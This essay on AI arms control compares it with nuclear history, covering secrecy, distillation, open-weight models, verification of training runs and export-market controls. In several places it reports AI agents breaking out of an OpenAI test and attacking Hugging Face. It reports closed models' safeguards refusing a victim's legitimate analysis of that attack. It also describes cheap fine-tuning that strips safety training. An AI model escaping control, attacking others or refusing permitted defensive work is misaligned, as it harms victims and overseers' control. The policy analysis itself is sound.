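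Secrecy also failed to stop the technology from spreading abroad. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The American government also helped the Soviet Union by publishing an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and set the limit of what his staff could discuss. The Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Groves removed a mention of an unexpected fault in the Hanford reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission. By 1946 Soviet physicists knew the bomb's design, while American war planners could not find out how many bombs the United States had.

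### Published research

AI research was public long before anyone proposed a treaty on it. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words in a passage together instead of one after another. Most leading language models, including those from China, still use some version of it.

Shared research gives diplomats a common technical vocabulary. Engineers everywhere measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that European Union law presumes a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ of these operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required reports on training runs above 10²⁶. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that use 10²⁶ as one test, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls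 could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing can disagree about where to set a limit without first explaining what they are counting, whereas American delegates in 1946 would have had to reveal secrets to have a similar conversation about nuclear technology.

The disadvantage of publication is that nobody can withdraw the research or bargain with it. In 1946 the United States still had nuclear secrets to trade, but it cannot use the transformer to bargain with China because the design is already public.

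Companies have become more guarded as the commercial stakes have risen. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 the company released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and hid most of those steps from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, and described how it had trained it. OpenAI's secrecy about its methods had not kept it ahead for long. DeepSeek already knew that the approach worked, and that knowledge was useful in itself, as it had been for Soviet readers of the Smyth Report.

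### Paid access and copying through outputs

When a company sells access to a model, the model stays on computers the company controls, and customers send it requests over the internet. Foreign governments and university researchers can buy access and test the model, whereas the Soviet Union could not buy an American bomb.

Such testing gives negotiators a public estimate of the lead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, compared Chinese models released in April with two strong American ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the institute found the best freely downloadable models to be four to seven months behind, depending on the measure. An official who doubts a company's claims about its lead can check them against such figures, but Bush and Conant had none to show Truman.

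The seller can also watch how customers use the model and cut off those who misuse it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had closed accounts used by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group to try to break into about 30 organisations. This control is useful, but the company exercises it and decides when to tell anyone.

Selling access also gives away part of a company's lead, because a rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation. The rival sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival never obtains the original parameters, but it saves some of the work of producing good training examples.

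In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly distilling American models on a large scale. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, threatened sanctions. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, which one independent index ranked third in the world. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance, and he had little reason to excuse a competitor. The researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation. Moonshot may well have trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models but developed most of its ability independently.

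A company that fears its model will be copied can hide the model's reasoning, limit the number of requests or block suspicious accounts. These defences also make independent testing harder. A safety researcher who sends thousands of systematic questions to a model may look much like a rival trying to distil it.

### Models that outsiders cannot buy

Developers usually run a new model inside the company before they sell it. In July, agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released, and outsiders learned what the unreleased model could do because of the attack.

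Unreleased models also make public estimates of a lead less reliable. The British institute compared only released models. The true gap is wider than four to seven months if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are, and narrower if the reverse is true. Each government can guess at what the other's companies have not released, much as American officials guessed at Soviet progress in the 1940s.

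Companies also restrict the most dangerous abilities of some models they release. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities. Anthropic also limits access to the strongest cyber abilities of Claude Mythos. Uren describes two programmes, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, that give selected security firms and researchers advanced models to look for flaws in widely used software.

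There is a good case for these restrictions. In three days in July, the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 security flaws. Researchers probably found them with AI tools, though nobody had confirmed this. Defenders need time to repair such flaws before attackers can find them just as easily. But the companies choose which defenders take part, which is a problem for international control because a foreign government whose hospitals and banks run the same software has no right to be included.

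### State secrets and trade secrets

In 1946 a few elected officials were entitled to the facts about the bomb. Truman could ask for an inventory, and the Atomic Energy Act required the new commission to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed. An AI company has to answer an official's questions only if a law or contract requires it. California's 2025 law, for instance, requires the largest developers to give state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. No comparable federal law covers every leading developer, so fewer public officials have a right to know about the most advanced AI models than had a right to know about the bomb.

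A company's leaders can therefore gain an advantage like the one Groves had. If an executive tells a minister that China is six months behind, or that a pause would be disastrous, the minister may be unable to check the company's evidence. The executive's errors could help the company's share price as easily as Groves's errors supported his views about the Soviet Union.

But trade secrecy is weaker than state secrecy. An employee who revealed details of the bomb with intent to harm the United States could face execution, while one who reveals a training method risks dismissal, a lawsuit and, occasionally, prosecution. AI researchers also move between rival companies and take much of what they know with them. In July, more than 1,200 of them signed a public statement on slowing development, something no group of Manhattan Project staff could have done in 1944.

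Commercial secrecy therefore conceals much less than wartime secrecy did about what existing models can do, but it conceals a good deal about how companies made them and what they are training next. That might not matter much to a government negotiating limits on products already for sale, but a partner in a treaty limiting training would want exactly this information. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could supply some of it, but only if their terms allow them to report to governments.

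### Why publishing weights is different

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Users then have complete copies, so the developer cannot cut off their access or repair their copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that nobody can recall such a model and that users can get round its safeguards.

A user can remove a model's safeguards with very little effort by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a small set of harmful examples. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten such examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. The AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could do this in minutes.

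If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an ability that first appears in a closed model in January will be available in a free, downloadable model between May and August. Arms control negotiations often take years. A treaty could still restrict later models but could do little about copies already on private computers.

The most capable open models still need expensive hardware to run well, so governments keep some influence through chip supply. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Governments' influence through chip supply weakens as smaller models improve. Gomes notes that people can already run compressed versions of many models on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

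### The case for keeping weights open

The software industry defended open weights in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers. More than 200 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. They argue that closed models are also dangerous, because a few providers control a critical technology and outsiders may not detect their failures. They also defend distillation as an ordinary research method and ask for narrow laws against unlawful copying.

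Anthropic did not sign the letter, but four days later it and Nvidia opposed a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The companies may be less united in private. Uren repeats a claim by an unnamed source close to the administration that leading developers or their allies ask for a ban every few months.

The best recent evidence for openness comes from the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use leading closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from somebody planning one. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, on its own machines, which kept its sensitive data in-house. It finished in hours a job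 that would normally take days. A trusted-access programme might have solved the problem, but Hugging Face would have had to join one before the attack.

Open weights also matter to countries that cannot build their own models. According to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. Most other governments can either download a model or rent one from a foreign company that can cut off their access. They may be reluctant to support a control regime that leaves them permanently dependent on two countries.

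Gomes also argues that bans push users towards unsupervised channels. His strongest evidence concerns chips, including a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors. This shows that buyers evade controls, but smugglers have to move each chip, while one published model can supply any number of users. Gomes points out that Qi and colleagues' attack worked on a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune. However, OpenAI could change its service after learning of the attack, while no one could change the copies of an open model that users already had.

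R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily. The answer depends on how many developers already have the capability. A ban on American releases would achieve little if Chinese companies published equally good models, and Just Security warns that such a ban would push foreign users towards those models. If only one or two companies have a dangerous new ability, restricting access can still delay its spread, and the government can still permit publication later, which it could not reverse.

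Regulators need not treat every model alike. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but would not exempt them from duties to reduce risk. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* suggests that developers seeking antitrust protection to cooperate on security should have to publish capable models on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk tests. This might make joint restraint at the frontier easier to approve, but the tests would have to be reliable, because a published model cannot be recalled.

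Ball argues that open weights slow progress because investors are less willing to pay for models that others will soon match for free. The International Center for Law and Economics disputes his reasoning. If he is right, publication spreads existing capabilities but delays new ones, which might suit governments that want time to negotiate. There is little sign of this delay so far, since Anthropic made its huge computing commitments while free Chinese models were improving.

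### China's proposed limits

Beijing has its own reasons to restrict publication. Its draft rules of October 2026 would add advanced models to the state's list of export-controlled technologies. Shivam reports that the draft covers models that reach the computing threshold, models with at least two trillion parameters, and models among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use many Chinese models through websites and paid services. The government accepted comments on the draft until 15 November.

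The export rule that the United States withdrew in May 2025 would have exempted published weights. The Chinese draft could require developers to seek permission before they publish. If both governments decided that the strongest models were too dangerous to give away, they could agree to stop their companies from publishing the weights of any model above a certain level. Each could easily see whether the other was complying, since a developer cannot publish a model in secret. The agreement would not prevent theft, and a company in a third country, such as Mistral in France, could still publish its own models.

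## Inspecting a technology with civilian and military uses

Most limits on AI would be harder to check than a ban on publishing weights. A government that wants to know what a rival's companies are training, and who will use it, has to look inside their data centres. The rival then has to decide how much it can let foreigners see.

States have faced this problem with many other technologies, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain why they solved it for some and failed with others. Almost all technologies, including ships and explosives, are dual-use to some degree, so the label explains very little. The paper uses two more precise measures, distinguishability and integration.

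### How much inspectors need to see, and how much they learn

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how countries develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could turn a civilian version into a weapon. A warship has guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a fermentation tank looks the same whether its use is civilian or military, so an outsider needs much closer access to find out what it is for.

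Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Its two attributes are the range of jobs the technology can do and the cost of each additional use. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because they can differ. For instance, armies use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it for little except controlling avalanches.

The more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspector can learn by accident. An inspector at a nuclear power station mostly learns about nuclear power. But suppose a treaty bans armed drones, and inspectors visit a factory that makes civilian ones. They may notice a weakness that these drones share with military drones the treaty doesn't cover, or work out how fast the country could build more drones in a war. They may also copy the design of a new power system.

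Inspectors therefore need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they can do more damage when integration is high. Combining the two variables gives four predictions, each shown here with one of Vaynman and Volpe's cases.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow use | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) |
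| Wide use | Inspections are risky, but states can mostly do without them (naval vessels) | "Dead zone": states need inspections but find them too risky (anti-satellite weapons after 1970) |

When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, American satellites could already photograph Soviet launch sites. But the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States asked for inspections on the ground, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in hardened silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed limits on missiles in 1972 and 1979. Better satellites may partly explain the change in the American position, but Vaynman and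 Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that emphasised the differences between missiles and space rockets.

The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships and aircraft carriers without using inspectors. A foreign inspector in a shipyard could have learned a great deal about other vessels, but intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction from outside the yard.

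Arms control in space became harder as spacecraft became more useful. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s both armies and companies depended on satellites, and a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was harmless but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could expose secrets about military and civilian spacecraft.

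The talks failed again in the late 1980s, while the same two governments were writing detailed inspection rules for missiles. This is good evidence that mistrust between the superpowers was not the only obstacle.

Vaynman and Volpe applied the theory to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms to carry them. They counted five of these twice because they changed enough over time, which makes 29 episodes. They scored 23 episodes as strong support for the theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral.

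### Why states accepted nuclear inspectors

Nuclear technology rated poorly on all four attributes of distinguishability. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and a country can do almost all the work towards a bomb within a civilian programme before it has to build anything that is obviously a weapon. The Central Intelligence Agency reported in 1957 that a country with large reactors and processing plants would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme. American officials could often find such plants from outside, but one explained in 1967 that they usually could not know what went on inside without an inspection.

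The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed most members to keep enriching uranium as long as they accepted safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe think these members agreed to close inspection because it revealed little about their other forces or industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to spy on the nuclear industry, but did not mention any risk to secrets outside it. They also thought inspections could help West Germany by reassuring Moscow that it was not secretly building a bomb.

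Private ownership affected inspection less than one might expect. The American government owned the Space Shuttle but could not find a way to show that it was harmless. Private companies such as Siemens were among West Germany's reactor builders, and they had to accept inspections. Chemical companies were also private, and negotiators protected their secrets through managed access.

The greater obstacle to inspection is that the technology is in general use, and commercial ownership is only one cause of this. Competing companies make a technology cheaper and look for new customers, which spreads it through the economy. But if a government laboratory had invented today's AI models, the same problem would have arisen once the country's army, intelligence agencies and hospitals were all using them.

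### An enrichment plant and a data centre

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies these ideas to foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, examined each stage from the chips and data to the finished product. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers what a foreign monitor would learn from a large training cluster. The table combines the two papers' points about AI with Vaynman and Volpe's account of nuclear plants.

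| Attribute | Enrichment plant | Frontier developer's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | The same machines can make reactor fuel and bomb material | The same chips can train civilian and military models |
| Development pathway | Shared until the final steps towards a weapon | Shared through most of the training, and sometimes all of it |
| Deployment pattern | Usually isolated from other activities | May serve companies, researchers, spies and soldiers at once |
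| Speed of conversion | Faster as the country builds up enriched uranium | Fast, since a developer can adapt a finished model cheaply |
| Range of uses | Mainly electricity and nuclear weapons | Much of the economy and many military tasks |
| Cost of another use | High | Low |

The two sites look similar in the first four rows, except for deployment, but very different in the last two. An inspector who examined a data centre's chips, connections, network traffic and training work could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites support its armed forces. The inspector might also learn how the company trains its models, probably its most valuable secret.

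The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much the civilian and military uses of AI now overlap. Hickey wrote in July 2024 that armed forces had made very limited use of foundation models. Two years later, the Defense Department feared losing access to Claude during an operation, while many businesses were paying for models from the same family.

Civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart from outside for both technologies. The table leaves out how much more reliably inspectors can assess nuclear material than AI models once they are inside. Reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb usually needs about 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell them apart by measuring a sample. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) emphasises that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against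 objective standards. Nobody can yet examine an AI model's parameters and reliably determine what harm it could do.

Inspectors could still count chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares chip registries to the accounts countries keep of nuclear material, and power monitoring to the environmental samples nuclear inspectors collect. The second comparison somewhat overstates the similarity, because a sample can reveal highly enriched uranium, whereas a power meter shows that a data centre is busy but not why. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adds that nuclear inspection is small enough in scale to be affordable, and that AI inspection may not be.

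### The prediction that controls on military AI will fail

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect outsiders to have great trouble telling military systems from civilian ones without studying their inner workings, and governments to refuse that access because it could expose many other weapons and products. They therefore think efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", even if governments come to agree that limits would benefit them all.

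Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than what they own. States would agree on which uses to ban and watch for the effects of those uses. The Geneva Protocol worked this way, banning the use of poison gas and germ weapons but not their possession. The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that states can respond only after the damage is done.

Some behaviour is also hard to observe. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) calls the agreement between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons a valuable first step. Yet nobody outside a command centre could easily tell whether a person or a model had made a decision. Cyberattacks have visible effects, but a victim may not know who is responsible. Rules on behaviour would offer even less protection against a model that escaped its developer's control, because no government would have chosen to break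 them.

The prediction about AI extends the theory, and none of the 29 episodes tested it. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They explain that including such technologies would have made the theory look stronger than it is. No treaty limits these technologies, but states also had little to gain from limiting them. If AI is as dangerous as some governments fear, they may try much harder to limit it than they tried to limit electricity.

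The evidence about the dead zone is also thinner than the total of 29 suggests, because only five episodes fall in it. One is motor vehicles, which the authors count as strong support even though they list no agreement and no attempt to reach one. They score early firearms, which are in another cell, as neutral for much the same result.

Vaynman and Volpe's scores for chemical and biological technology raise a more serious doubt. From the 1950s on, they score the two the same way: military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and military use is narrow while civilian use is wide. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry in the cell where intrusive inspection can work. They explain chemistry's placement by the narrow role of chemical weapons in the armed forces, but biological weapons also had a narrow role. The placements match what happened to the two treaties, but a reader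 could not have predicted the difference from the scores alone.

Researchers can also score the same technology differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a preprint on failures of coordination, rates nuclear technology as separable because inspectors can monitor enrichment levels. Vaynman and Volpe rate it as hard to distinguish because civilian and military plants look alike. Both judgements are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether one assesses the plant or the uranium.

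The theory still explains well why negotiators should expect trouble with AI, but it gives much weaker grounds for thinking they can't overcome it, especially if a treaty covers something narrower than all military AI.

### Choosing something smaller to inspect

Governments have made treaties easier to verify by narrowing them. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests, and both continued them for decades.

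*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) considered broad bans on AI unlikely to succeed because the technology has so many uses. A treaty could instead cover only the largest training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Very few civilian activities need so much computing, and inspectors could measure the size of a run without deciding whether the model was for military or civilian use.

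They would have to check that declared work was what the developer claimed and that the resulting models followed the rules. They would also have to make sure that known data centres were not doing undeclared work, and that nobody had hidden another one. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to collect evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
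- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three need more research before they could resist a determined government. States could use the others sooner, but nobody knows how often they would detect a violation.

One method of inspection is to account for the hours that chips spend working. Suppose a treaty limits each training run to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so a run at the limit would use about 70 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has about 88 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors could rule out such a run in that year by accounting for about a fifth of those hours. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account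 for 92 per cent.

Developers could also divide a training run between sites, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at all of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. It proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside the group. The group could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without reading the company's code.

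*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of a cluster that would record the cluster's traffic so that it could be checked later by a method both sides trust. Such devices need what Daley calls "filterability", meaning that the host can confirm that inspectors received the evidence of compliance and nothing else. He considers it unproven that any system could achieve this against a hostile state.

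Better instruments may make agreement harder. Someone with enough records of power use and chip activity could work out when a company runs its experiments, and future AI could learn more from old records than anyone can today. The host might therefore provide less information, which would make its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access.

Governments could reduce the military part of this risk by keeping their armed forces' work out of the data centres that inspectors visit. These data centres would then resemble chemical plants in having wide civilian use but little direct military use. The separation would cost money, and inspectors would need some assurance that nobody was breaking the treaty at the military sites.

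### Limiting dangerous abilities or weapons

A treaty could also ban models with particular abilities. Hickey mentions self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. He suggests a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Governments would test each other's models for dangerous abilities, and allies could try this first.

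Testing AI models would be easiest with those already on sale. A test of a military model might reveal a secret, such as whether it can find mobile nuclear missiles. Developers could also train a model on the test questions or submit a different model from the one they use. Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a secure area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. The tests are also still unreliable.

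Hickey thinks it is more practical to limit the weapons that a model can control. He rates algorithms as very hard to distinguish, data and computing power as only a little easier, and military hardware as highly distinguishable. A missile has a known range and needs a launcher. Unlike a general model, the American missile defence system Aegis can signal a limited purpose when deployed, because it can stop some missiles but not others.

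Hickey's proposal answers part of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, which claims that nobody can restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI. The claim is convincing for basic research, where the same discovery may help a drug company and an air force. It is much less convincing for missiles and armed drones, which few civilian companies need. Inspectors could count these weapons but would still struggle to prove which software the weapons run, since an operator can change it after the inspection.

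### What a narrower treaty would miss

A limit on large training runs would do little to restrict many weapons that already use AI. Drones often rely on small, specialised models, which developers can train on far fewer chips. Armed forces could also use any model that complied with the limit, or adapt one for military work. Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism may well be right for these systems.

The limit would also become less effective as developers learned to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed for the same result halved each year, a model that first took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 3 × 10²⁴ after five years, far below the limit. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to inspect more data centres and interfere with more civilian work. Developers can also improve a model's performance by using more computing for each answer, without another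 large training run.

Restrictions on AI research would address part of the problem of inspecting a technology with civilian and military uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including methods for finding secret projects and for monitoring organisations that do high-risk work. Inspectors would have to know what researchers are trying to discover, which is what a company or an army most wants to hide.

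Inspectors could also miss hidden data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could detect a site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100 chips, but it bases this on a single analysis. On the earlier assumptions, such a site would need more than nine months to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. That might give other governments time to find it, though the estimate does not establish the smallest site they could detect. The paper also acknowledges that legal and commercial objections may stop verification before technical problems do.

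### What limits would cost civilians

Any limit on large training runs would also delay or prevent useful civilian products. Hickey calls controls on computing power "a coarse tool" for this reason. He cites research suggesting that software built on foundation models could help with about half the tasks in the economy, though software that can help with a task does not necessarily save much money.

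The cost depends heavily on how long the limit lasts. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every year and each adds $100 billion to annual economic output. If governments paused development for one year and then let it resume at the old pace, output would be $100 billion lower than otherwise in each of the next ten years, for a total loss of $1 trillion. If they stopped development permanently, the loss would be $100 billion in the first year, $200 billion in the second, and so on, for a total of $5.5 trillion over the decade.

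These figures are invented, but they show why a permanent cap would be much harder to defend than a pause. Even a cap might be worth its cost if it prevented a catastrophe. In this example, the one-year pause would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by more than one percentage point. But people disagree enormously about that chance, while companies can count their lost sales.

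Governments would also see slower economic growth as a loss of power. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, attribute the rapid rise in American and Chinese AI spending to AI's potential to make a state much stronger. A ban on battleships saved governments money, but a cap on AI could reduce both their tax revenue and their military strength.

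The Non-Proliferation Treaty kept its civilian cost down by permitting enrichment under inspection. An AI treaty could similarly allow large training runs if developers declared them in advance and let monitors in. Daley considers such an arrangement, meant to warn each side of what the other is doing, but he thinks a country expecting a decisive lead would have little reason to join. The treaty could also require safety tests before a company released a model. If the tests delayed each release by two months but did not delay work on the next model, the loss in the example above would be about $170 billion over ten years, compared with $1 trillion for the pause.

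## How export markets strengthen and weaken controls

When the United States presented its plan for atomic energy in 1946, nobody had a nuclear power station to sell. The rules that lasted came between the 1950s and the 1970s, while companies in the United States, Canada, West Germany and France were competing for reactor orders abroad. A simple contrast between a secret state bomb and a commercial AI industry leaves out this period. Governments could offer reactors in return for inspections, but the sales also gave them a reason to ask less of a good customer.

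### Reactors in exchange for inspections

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that countries with nuclear technology should share its peaceful uses. Under his proposal, known as Atoms for Peace, they would give uranium to an international agency, which would use it in medicine, farming and electricity generation. This reversed American policy, since the 1946 Act had barred the exchange of industrial information. The 1954 Act, which let American companies own reactors, also let the government sign supply agreements with other countries. A country that signed one could obtain a research reactor, fuel and training if it promised not to use them for weapons and accepted checks.

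The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 to spread nuclear technology and check its use. It never became the uranium bank that Eisenhower had described, because suppliers preferred to deal with their customers directly, but it gradually took over the inspections. Its early safeguards usually covered only what a country had imported, so a government could buy one reactor, build another itself and keep inspectors out of the one it built.

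The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed this gap for the states that joined. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. These members could tolerate the safeguards because inspectors learned little about the rest of their economies. In return, they gained a right to trade in peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All members agreed to export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under safeguards. But France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa stayed out at first and could still buy reactors under the older rules.

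It is hard to say how much the promise of trade contributed to the treaty's success. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only nine have them today. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear policy specialist writing in Asterisk, gives most of the credit to military alliances, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing belief that respectable countries do not build the bomb. He does not list access to reactors, and he points out that Atoms for Peace helped spread the skills and plants that made so many countries capable of building a weapon.

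A country such as West Germany or South Korea could have lost American military protection as well as American reactor fuel if it had built a bomb. Governments that offer AI chips in exchange for following safety rules may have less influence if chips are all they can withhold.

### How suppliers undercut one another

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, before the International Atomic Energy Agency existed, and had obtained a promise of peaceful use but no right to inspections.

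West Germany's agreement with Brazil, signed in June 1975, showed how competition could weaken a supplier's conditions. The American company Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor, but the United States would not sell plants that enriched uranium or extracted plutonium from used fuel. It had also stopped taking firm orders for new fuel in 1974, so Brazil doubted it could rely on American supplies. West Germany offered up to eight reactors and both kinds of plant, in a deal worth several billion dollars. It required safeguards on everything it supplied, but Brazil was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could keep inspectors away from anything it developed independently. Brazil's armed forces later worked on enrichment in secret.

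A French company contracted to build a plant in Pakistan that would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Pakistan had one small power reactor, so the commercial case for the plant was weak. France obtained safeguards on the plant in 1976, but the United States pressed both governments to drop the project, and France stopped work in 1978. By then French engineers had handed over many of the plans.

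These suppliers faced much the same choice as AI companies that would like to pause, because a seller that insisted on strict conditions could lose the contract to one that did not. After the Indian test, seven governments therefore began to meet privately in London. The Soviet Union took part, as did France, which had not joined the treaty. The group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published common guidelines in 1978. These built on the "trigger list" that an earlier committee, with several of the same members, had issued in 1974. Exporting any item on the list triggered a demand for safeguards. The buyer also had to promise not to make any nuclear explosive, to guard the material and to pass on the same conditions if it resold anything.

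The suppliers could still compete on price, quality and loans, but no longer by asking for fewer safeguards. Under the guidelines, they agreed only to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and plutonium plants. France and West Germany went further and announced that they would sell no more plutonium plants, although West Germany kept its agreement with Brazil.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export controls still had large gaps. Until 1992 the group did not require buyers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept inspections of all their nuclear work, and it had no common list of dual-use equipment such as precision machine tools, which Iraq had bought from Western companies in the 1980s. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, bought parts from European firms and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia,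 which was not a member of the group, made some of the parts for Libya. Commercial interests also played a part in 2008, when the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule on full inspections. American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell reactors there.

Robichaud nevertheless thinks the controls held up surprisingly well, because they made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build. Commercial rivalry also didn't prevent the superpowers from cooperating. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet interests competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements.

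### "Chips for Peace"

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a similar exchange for AI. O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, wanted the United States and its democratic allies to lead a group of states committed to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous models away from states that refused to join. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

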